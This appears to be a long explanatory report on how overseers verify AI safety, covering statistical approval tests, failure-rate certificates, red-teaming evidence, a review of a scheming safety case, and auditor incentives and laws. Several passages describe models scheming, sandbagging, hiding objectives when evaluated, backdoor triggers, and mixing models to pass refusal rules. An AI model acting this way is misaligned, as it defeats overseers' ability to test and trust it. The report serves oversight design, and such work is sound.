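Developers also decide how much evidence to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models applicants who choose whether to take part and how much evidence to gather. It treats these choices as ordinary business decisions rather than malice, with applicants weighing costs, revenue and the likely result of a trial. An overseer can safely let a developer run a larger test if the false-acceptance rate is the same at every size and the developer fixes the size in advance. Fixing the size prevents the developer from stopping when its results happen to look good by chance.

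### Letting the developer stop when it likes

Another kind of test remains valid even if the developer watches the results and chooses when to stop. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and, if the system is unsafe, doesn't rise on average. Suppose "unsafe" means failing at least 10% of tasks. The overseer multiplies the score by 1.05 after each success and by 0.55 after each failure. For a system that fails exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

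0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

An unsafe developer is then like a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever turning $1 into $100. If the overseer approves a system when its score reaches 100, the false-acceptance rate is at most 1%, no matter when the developer stops testing. A system that never fails reaches that score after 95 tasks, and one that fails 2% of the time needs about 130.

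Statisticians call a non-negative score an e-value if it averages at most 1 for every unsafe system. Bates and colleagues prove that no unsafe applicant can expect to profit from a reward scheme if and only if the reward is always C times an e-value. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this result to evidence that builds up over time and to applicants who choose when to stop collecting it.

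Their results also allow approval in stages. The chance that an unsafe system's score ever reaches a is at most 1/a, so a reward of r at that level is worth at most r/a to an unsafe developer. The overseer can offer several rewards as long as these amounts add up to no more than C. For example, it could allow a limited release worth 50 at a score of 20, and a full release worth another 450 at a score of 180:

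50 ÷ 20 + 450 ÷ 180 = 5

A developer with a safe system earns some reward sooner, but has to reach 180 instead of 100 for full approval. Chugg and colleagues assume that the overseer can't take back the early rewards. They also leave out the cost of each further round of testing, though that cost could lead a developer with a safe system to give up early. Bates and colleagues include the cost but fix the number of rounds in advance.

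### When a checklist cannot work perfectly

Fees and error rates can't make every requirement enforceable. In a perfect result, every non-compliant developer stays away and every compliant one finds it worthwhile to apply. Singh and colleagues prove that an overseer that sees only a system's outputs can achieve this if and only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and systems exactly on the borderline count as non-compliant.

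A single requirement, such as refusing more than 90% of dangerous requests, meets this condition. If two models each refuse less than 90%, a service that picks between them at random also does.

A checklist may accept a mix of two models that it would reject individually. Suppose a system must refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 100% of the biology requests but only 84% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a service that sends each request to A or B at random, with equal probability, refuses 92% of both kinds on average, so it complies.

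To see why this makes perfection impossible, suppose the overseer uses one randomly chosen answer to decide how much the developer may earn. To keep A and B away, the overseer must keep the licence's average value to each of them no higher than the fee. The mixture gives A's answers half the time and B's the other half, so its licence is worth the average of those two values, which is also no more than the fee. A single model that refuses 92% of both kinds gives the same pattern of answers as the mixture, so its developer stays away too. A licence valuable enough to attract that developer would also be profitable for at least one of A and B.

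A longer test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With thousands of questions, the overseer can test the two subjects separately and easily tell a 92% model from A and B. But if each test passes borderline systems 1% of the time, a compliant model that refuses just over 90% of both kinds has only about a 0.01% chance of passing both tests. Its developer would need a 1% chance to make applying worthwhile.

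The overseer then has to choose which error to make. It can treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant, which rejects A, B and the mixture but also some compliant developers. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. Requiring an average refusal rate above 95% would guarantee more than 90% in each subject, because neither rate can exceed 100%. However, it would also reject the 92% model.

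Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to get around a rule without improving any model. The mixture meets this rule as written, so whether it is a loophole depends on the rule's purpose. Here it probably is one, because anyone who resends a refused hacking request may reach the weaker model. An overseer with access to the company's systems could also see the developer switching between models, which the theorem doesn't account for.

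The experiments are small. In one, an overseer bans three patterns of results and a provider mixes all three equally. The provider gets a licence if the overseer only compares the mixture with each banned pattern separately, but not if the overseer also bans mixtures. Another uses an image classifier that must not tell waterbirds from landbirds by the background. In the training photos, 95% of waterbirds appear on water. A provider pays a fee of 15 and can earn at most 250. A provider whose model is trained to avoid the shortcut earns the full 250, while one with an ordinary model never earns back the fee. The difference comes from hard photos, such as a waterbird on land.

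In the last experiment, the share of positive predictions had to differ by less than 60 percentage points between two groups. The overseer's score overstated the gap, so providers with a gap of 50 points did not take part even though they complied, while those with a gap of 45 points did. All these results are for simulated providers that maximise profit. To use such licences, a real overseer would also need the power to cap a company's earnings according to its test results.

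### What a clean result proves

The spot-check formula also gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If the system completes n independent trials without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
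| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | One every ten days |

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Similar trials also provide less evidence. If 1,000 test questions are 100 requests in ten wordings each, the upper limit with no failures could be as high as 3% instead of 0.3%.

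In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or 0.5%. If none of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, produces a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only 23%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer can't halve the odds.

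Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are useful for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur is replying both to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless and to companies that claim too much for them.

Better attacks can provide stronger evidence of safety than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if attackers succeed equally often against safe and unsafe systems, their results provide no evidence about whether a system is safe, however high their success rate.

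Some methods estimate rare failure rates with far fewer trials than direct testing. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, an engineering method that treats a rare failure as the last of several steps, each with about a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate directly takes about 100 million trials, whereas six steps with 1,000 trials each take 6,000. *SCARCE* learns the steps from data, so experts don't have to define them, and it still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. But a backdoor triggered only by one exact phrase may have no intermediate steps to find.

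### Certificates with a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certificates that state a maximum failure rate. A public authority first decides what rate is acceptable and which conditions the certificate covers. The developer then samples the system's behaviour under those conditions, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. How much risk to accept is a political question, and a developer that set the limit after seeing the test results could choose one its system already met.

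The example is a car's automatic emergency brake, held to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The method adds random disturbances such as glare to images of pedestrians and records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It fits a normal curve to these confidence scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. It then averages the estimates over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

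Levy and Perl cite as an advantage that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images. Even the simple zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion. Their braking example illustrates the procedure but doesn't certify a real system.

The curve doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. On small networks with 300 neurons, the method came within 1% of the exact answer. That is good enough for a limit of 5%, but an error of a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times larger than a limit of one in a billion. When the disturbances are typing errors, the figures for language models often don't follow a normal curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. For now, the framework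 suits moderate failure rates under ordinary conditions, not catastrophic misuse.

A certificate also applies only to the version the developer tested. Levy and Perl require a new one after every material update or change in how people use the system. If a limit takes 3 million clean trials to establish, the developer has to run another 3 million after each update. The overseer could let old evidence count if the developer shows that an update can't have affected the behaviour in question, but that is hard to show for a model whose abilities all depend on the same weights.

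### An outside review of a safety case

A failure rate measures how often one kind of event happens in one set of conditions. A safety case has to connect many such pieces of evidence to a conclusion, and a reviewer has to check that reasoning as well as the evidence.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

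Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Each first read it alone and noted concerns, so the group wouldn't settle too early on one view. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and built the strongest opposing arguments they could. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim early on and letting the company comment on a draft.

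Many of the gaps they found were in what the case left unsaid.

| What the reviewers needed | What they found |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | No clear statement of whether Google DeepMind used it to approve the model or published it only as research |
| A definition of severe harm | None, so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties |
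| A description of the system | No indication of whether the case covers the model alone or also its tools and memory |
| A description of its use | "Internal deployment", without saying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or who would oversee it |
| An expiry condition | No account of what change in the model's behaviour would make the case invalid |

The expiry condition matters because developers are working to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. For example, a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation.

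The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it gets past ordinary controls, and a deliberate change could do the same.

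They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks stealth and awareness on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use. Their arguments against the case include that it doesn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and that human oversight of AI suffers from fatigue, time pressure and too much trust in the machine. They also argue that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, which aviation and nuclear regulators also require.

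Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain every item in the table before they start, analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and search the whole argument for doubts that could overturn it. Developers should say which parts of the case they consider weakest. If they keep some evidence secret, they should say that it exists and let trusted reviewers see it.

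The review held the case to the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than Google DeepMind intended. The reviewers praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Their own process would also need to speed up, because one round of review takes three months and major releases are, on average, only 110 days apart. They say that closer contact would have let them send the case back as soon as they noticed the first gaps.

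### Claims that behaviour alone cannot settle

Some claims may be impossible to support with behavioural tests, however many an overseer runs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that such tests can show that a model has an ability or that its bias is within some limit, but object to using them to show that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it is being evaluated produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion formally for models that can recognise an evaluation, and adds that deeper testing of the same kind doesn't help.

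The argument is weaker for a model that recognises only some tests, because the tests it doesn't recognise still provide evidence, as in Kovařík and colleagues' coding example.

Defenders of behavioural tests reply that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without proof that they will never fail. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. Neither is true of frontier AI yet. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also behave better when it is being tested.

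They propose adding evidence from inside the model. They cite experiments in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In their proposed pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways. A probe must detect when a request calls for refusal. Disabling the parts of the model that the developer says are responsible must make it refuse less. Comparing the model before and after safety training must show that the training produced this mechanism.

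An independent body sets minimum scores in advance, and the developer can agree to stricter minimums but not looser ones. A verifier then repeats all three tests in a sealed computing environment, within a fixed budget such as one day on one high-end chip, and publishes the result whether or not the claim holds up. These rules also address retries and selective reporting.

Critics of this approach say that research on models' internals is too immature to rely on. A probe can give the right answers without measuring anything that matters for safety, and developers could train models to produce the signals that verifiers expect. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection. They ask for three kinds of evidence because a false signal is less likely to appear in all three, and they want the pilot to be voluntary. They expect probes and smaller experiments to work on models with 7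 to 70 billion parameters, but they don't expect the full set of tests to work on the largest models yet. The pilot would cover only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples. A developer could claim that a model refuses certain requests, but not that it has no hidden objective, so even a successful pilot would leave the hardest claims unverified.

The overseer can also ask the developer to support a different claim. Under an approach called AI control, the developer argues that its safeguards, such as limits on what the model can change without human approval, would prevent serious harm even if the model had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this is true only while the safeguards hold. But the overseer can test the safeguards by having a red team play the part of a hostile model, which doesn't depend on the real model revealing its aims. If the developer can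 support only this claim, the overseer can limit its approval to uses in which those safeguards are in place.

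## How to check the auditors

An audit's chance of exposing a violation depends on the auditor's incentives as well as its methods. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays can keep its client by searching less thoroughly or by omitting findings from its report. Suppose the auditor in the running example still notices skimping 80% of the time but reports only half of what it notices. The detection probability falls to 40%, and the deterrence condition requires the overseer to audit 50% of releases instead of 25%. If the auditor reports only a quarter, even auditing every release barely deters skimping. The overseer may not realise this, because a lenient auditor's clean report looks the same as an honest auditor's.

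### Why bounties can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a model of a market for AI audits to argue that one obvious remedy, paying auditors for the violations they catch, can destroy the market.

In the model, a government sets the auditors' pay but can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. Each of the 50 auditors chooses which to be. A careful auditor spends 1 unit more per company on tools and skilled staff and catches unsafe development 60% of the time, while a careless one never catches it. Fifty AI companies race to release a new capability. Each company chooses to develop safely every time, skip safety work every time to go faster, or check what kind of auditor it has and develop safely only if the auditor is careful. A company that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

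The auditors and companies mostly copy others that are doing better and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating their best strategies. This is the approach of evolutionary game theory. Bova and colleagues use the model to find which behaviour is most common in the long run under two pay schemes. Under the first, the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under the second, which they call vigilant incentives, it pays 1.2 for every company audited but takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe development.

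| What companies do | Bounty: careful auditor earns | Bounty: careless auditor earns | Vigilant: careful auditor earns | Vigilant: careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the bottom row. Under the bounty scheme, companies with careful auditors develop safely, so those auditors have nothing to catch and lose the 1 they invested. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because they would never collect it. In the long run, no auditor is careful, and companies skip safety work even where they would be better off as a group if they all developed safely.

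Under the vigilant scheme, careful auditors earn 0.2 in the same row and careless ones earn nothing. The government only has to pay slightly more than the extra cost of careful work. Many auditors then become careful, but not all. If companies get used to developing safely whatever their auditor does, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (top row). Auditors then become careless, and some companies return to unsafe development.

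Bova and colleagues also mixed the schemes, and found that paying 20% of the money as bounties destabilised the market, while paying 10% did little damage. The figures in the table explain this if the total stays at 1.2. Paying 20% in bounties cuts the vigilant payment to 0.96, which no longer covers the extra cost of careful work, whereas paying 10% leaves 1.08, which still does. Bounties may therefore do harm mainly by using up money, and a government with a larger budget might afford some.

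The collapse also depends on developers being able to tell which auditors are careful. If they couldn't, some would misjudge their auditor and get caught, so bounties could support some careful auditors. This would resemble the inspection game without commitment, where a few violations persist and make audits worthwhile. But a developer that works with an auditor for months probably has a good idea of how careful it is.

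Vigilant incentives reduce unsafe development less when there are ten companies instead of 50, and frontier AI has fewer than ten leading developers. A government that does the audits itself deters unsafe development more reliably than the private market, even with the same 60% detection rate. Bova and colleagues still favour private auditors, because government audits would also slow companies down when the risks are low enough that speed is worth more than safety. That drawback matters much less if a failure would do great harm to the public.

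### When nobody discovers the miss

The vigilant scheme assumes that the government discovers every miss. Suppose instead that it discovers a share q of them. A careless auditor with an unsafe client then keeps its payment the rest of the time. If the payment is g, careful work pays better only if

g × q > 1

If the government pays each auditor 1.2 times the extra cost of careful work, it has to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers only 5%, it has to pay each auditor more than 20 times that cost.

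A miss may come to light if a model causes a serious accident or an employee reports what happened. But a developer that skipped its safety tests may be lucky and have no accident, and nobody outside the company may ever learn of a stolen copy of the weights. Other misses may come to light only years later, after the auditor has gone out of business. The scheme is therefore weakest for the rare, severe failures that an overseer most wants to prevent.

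A penalty on top of the lost payment would reduce the amount the government has to pay. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, a large enough penalty eliminated careless auditing except where risks were lowest. But even the careful auditors in the simulations miss 40% of unsafe development, and they might leave the market if they faced the same penalty for an honest miss. The overseer needs a way to find out how well auditors work without waiting for an accident. The most direct way is to repeat some of their audits.

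### Re-inspecting audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The factories hired and paid the auditors. The system had safeguards on paper, including a three-year limit on auditing the same factory and the threat of losing certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

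Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for it and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report said.
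- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-inspected some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might.

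| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an auditor might place an invented number to avoid attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining.

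The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but only those facing a heavy penalty had much reason to change.

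The experiment tested all the parts of the package together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues find some evidence that accuracy pay helped, because auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when it began. But the best auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst, while travelling to the factory and taking the samples cost about 26,000 rupees, so the bonus alone was too small to make an honest audit more profitable than an invented one. Auditors probably also feared that the regulator would drop or decertify them.

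Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the re-inspectors began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives the regulator and the auditors no say in the assignments. The state also kept a fixed fee, which the factories pay. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require checks on auditors' work. India's national rules now also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

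An AI audit would be harder to repeat than a chimney inspection. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same method ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. The overseer would have to require developers to keep the exact version and records that the first auditor examined. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms. If only two or three firms can audit a frontier model, a developer can build a relationship with all of them.

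### What penalty makes careful work pay

Suppose the overseer assigns and pays auditors itself, and re-audits a random tenth of their audits. A careful audit costs the auditor $2 million and a careless one $0.5 million, so carelessness saves $1.5 million. A re-audit recognises careless work 80% of the time. The auditor's expected penalty has to be at least as large as its saving:

0.1 × 0.8 × penalty ≥ $1.5 million

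The penalty must therefore be at least $18.75 million, or about nine times the cost of a careful audit. If each re-audit costs the same as the original, re-auditing a tenth of audits adds about a tenth to the overseer's costs. If re-auditors also wrongly condemn 5% of careful audits, the minimum penalty rises to $20 million. A careful auditor would then expect to lose an average of $100,000 per audit to wrongful penalties, which the fee would have to cover.

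This assumes that the re-auditor judges the work itself, for example by checking the first auditor's notes and repeating some of its tests. If the overseer penalised only missed violations, a careless auditor would be safe whenever its client happened to comply. Suppose that 5% of releases involve a violation, a careful auditor finds 80% of them, and a re-audit independently does the same. A re-audit then exposes a miss in 80% of violations for a careless auditor and in 16% for a careful one, who misses a fifth of them. The penalty would have to satisfy

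0.1 × 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.16) × penalty ≥ $1.5 million

That comes to about $470 million, or over $2.3 billion if only 1% of releases involve a violation. When audits deter developers more effectively, there are fewer violations to miss, so we can learn less about the auditors from the ones they do miss, and bounties fail for much the same reason.

The overseer could also plant faults for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer might insert a few false safety records into the set it gives the auditor. This would test auditors even if every developer complied. However, the developer would have to keep the secret, and careful auditors would lose some time on faults that weren't real.

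Laziness is also the cheapest temptation to deter. An auditor that finds a violation may gain much more by keeping quiet about it.

| What the auditor gains | Penalty needed if the overseer re-audits 10% | Penalty needed if it re-audits 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Saves $1.5 million by doing careless work | $18.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Keeps a client worth $10 million in future profit | $125 million | $25 million |
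| Takes the largest bribe the developer would pay | $1.15 billion | $150 million |

The bribe is so large because the developer faces a fine of $100 million. If the overseer re-audits 10% of audits, the developer still has an 8% chance of exposure after paying the bribe, so it would pay up to $92 million for silence. If the overseer re-audits 50%, the chance of exposure is 40%, and the developer would pay up to $60 million.

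Few audit firms could pay such penalties, so the overseer might instead ban a firm from auditing. If the firm earns $0.5 million profit on each of ten audits a year, a four-year ban costs it $20 million, just enough to deter careless work. Higher fees would make the ban more costly. Outweighing the other two temptations this way would be very expensive, so it is better to reduce them as much as possible. With random assignment and central payment, an auditor doesn't lose a client by reporting a violation. These measures also make bribes harder to arrange, though a developer could still offer the auditor's staff well-paid jobs.

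### Inspectors who come back

Even government inspectors who take no money from the companies they inspect may become less effective as they get to know those companies. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) linked 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over seven years to 2,863 later recalls, in which companies withdrew or corrected faulty products. The data covered 2,244 factories that make medical devices for the US market.

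A good inspection result reliably predicted fewer recalls only on an investigator's first visit to a factory. Whatever the result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third than after the first.

One explanation is that the factory relaxes its standards once its managers know the investigator. Earlier research counted the violations inspectors found, but a low count can mean a better factory or a less careful inspector. Ball says in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate.

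The FDA didn't assign investigators at random, so they may have returned more often to factories that were riskier anyway. Factories whose devices needed the strictest kind of approval did get more repeat visits. But Ball and colleagues accounted for device type and past recalls, and the pattern remained when they allowed for differences between investigators. The result for third visits is less certain because there were only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits.

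The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* suggests that an overseer may not have to ban repeat visits. Recall risk rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits, as happened in 73% of repeat inspections, but not when a different investigator had visited in between. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The FDA hadn't tried rotation, so the estimate depends on familiarity being the true cause of the higher risk.

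### Rotation or a permanent presence

The medical-device results seem to favour sending a new auditor each time. But a device inspector can judge a factory on one visit more easily than a newcomer can judge an AI developer. If a new auditor needs two months to learn how the company works, that takes up 17% of a one-year assignment but only 6% of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better when an auditor has to learn a client's complicated accounts.

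A further step is to station examiners in the company permanently, as some bills in the US Congress would do. *The Frontier Scenario* (2026), a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes ten to twelve federal examiners working inside an AI company, as Federal Reserve supervisors do in the largest US banks. They can see internal test results and records of who raised concerns with whom. When an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the lead examiner asks why. The examiners also estimate how much of the company's research is automated, and the regulator compares their estimates with the company's figures.

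A visiting auditor might not know that the evaluation used to take six weeks. A permanent team also sees the company on ordinary days, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for an audit. But examiners who share an office with the staff for years have far more opportunity to become familiar with them than an investigator who has visited three times. They may come to accept the company's view of which risks matter, or hope to work there. The scenario illustrates a proposal and is not evidence that resident examiners would stay independent.

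Americans for Responsible Innovation partly addresses this by having a separate team from a national laboratory test the models. The team specialises in one kind of risk, tests every developer's models for it, and uses tests that the developer has never seen. In the scenario, the team finds that a model is better at cyberattacks than the developer's own tests had shown.

The overseer could also rotate the resident examiners a few at a time. If a team of twelve serves three-year terms and four members leave each year, the other eight will have at least a year's experience when the newcomers arrive. A different team could re-audit a random share of the examiners' work, including some of the matters they decided not to pursue. Examiners who have grown too close to a company may stop raising concerns, and a re-audit limited to their written findings would miss that.

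## How current and proposed AI audit rules measure up

As of December 2026, no US law yet requires frontier AI developers to undergo outside safety audits. Illinois will be the first state to require them, from January 2028. The European Commission can already evaluate models but doesn't have to. Six US companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Legislators in Washington and California have proposed stricter rules.

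The table compares these rules and proposals. Press accounts of the newest bills leave out some details, which the table marks with a dash.

| Rule and status | How often | What the developer knows beforehand | Auditor's access | Who picks the auditor | Sanction | Detects or accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, with audits from 2028 | Once a year | The date and the auditor | The Act sets the terms | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Detects |
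| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | No audit, only reports | What it has to publish | None | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | Detects |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, with a registry due by 2029 | No audits of their own | Which auditors have registered | None | Whoever orders the audit, from the registry | Unregistered auditors can't do the work | Neither |
| EU AI Act: Commission powers since August 2026 | No schedule | The reasons and the deadline, from a formal request | The model and, if needed, its source code | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Detects |
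| White House commitments: voluntary | One auditor hired by December 31, 2026, with no finishing date | The date and the auditor | No published terms | The developer | None | Detects |
| FRONTIER Act: July 2026 text of a bill since revised | Yearly; at least every six months for the largest developers, plus extra checks on demand | The regular cycle, but not the extra checks | All records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension | Detects |
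| MONITOR Act: bill | Before each release | Its own release date | — | — | No release without approval | Accepts |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Before each internal or external use | That evaluators are always there | Evaluators work inside the company | The government | Blocked release; liability for harm | Mostly accepts |
| California's Assure Act: introduced December 2026 | Auditors stay in the company | That auditors are always there | Auditors work inside the company | — | Emergency halt to training | Detects |

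### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois, California and New York all make large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days will release three or four more before 2028.

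According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer hires the auditor and can arrange the date of the visit. The auditor can still catch a release that the developer never tested, but probably won't catch that the developer switched off monitoring and restored it before the visit.

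The audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, which also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. If a developer promises only "appropriate testing" instead of a specific test, such as asking every model 1,000 dangerous questions, the auditor has almost nothing to check.

### Reports and registries in California

California's SB 53 relies on publication. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Published claims are useful to an overseer because specific claims can be proven false. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the probability of an audit depends on the state's interest and budget.

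Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. They regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the verification organisations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum.

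A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but it can't show whether a qualified auditor did a particular audit carefully. California's registry is also due a year after Illinois's audits begin. Virginia may help, because its legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

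OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian system could fragment standards further.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents don't show whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

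This is the only enacted rule in the table under which the overseer picks the auditor. It also has by far the largest fines, and providers can be fined for refusing access.

The EU AI Act's weakness is that it doesn't say how many models the Commission will evaluate, so developers have to guess their chance of being audited from how often the Commission does so. Evaluations are also likely to follow visible problems, which favours developers that hide their violations well. And the Commission can't surprise a developer, because its request for access has to state its reasons and set a deadline. The Commission could fix the first problem without new legislation by announcing a minimum number of evaluations a year and choosing some of the models at random.

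### Promises to the White House

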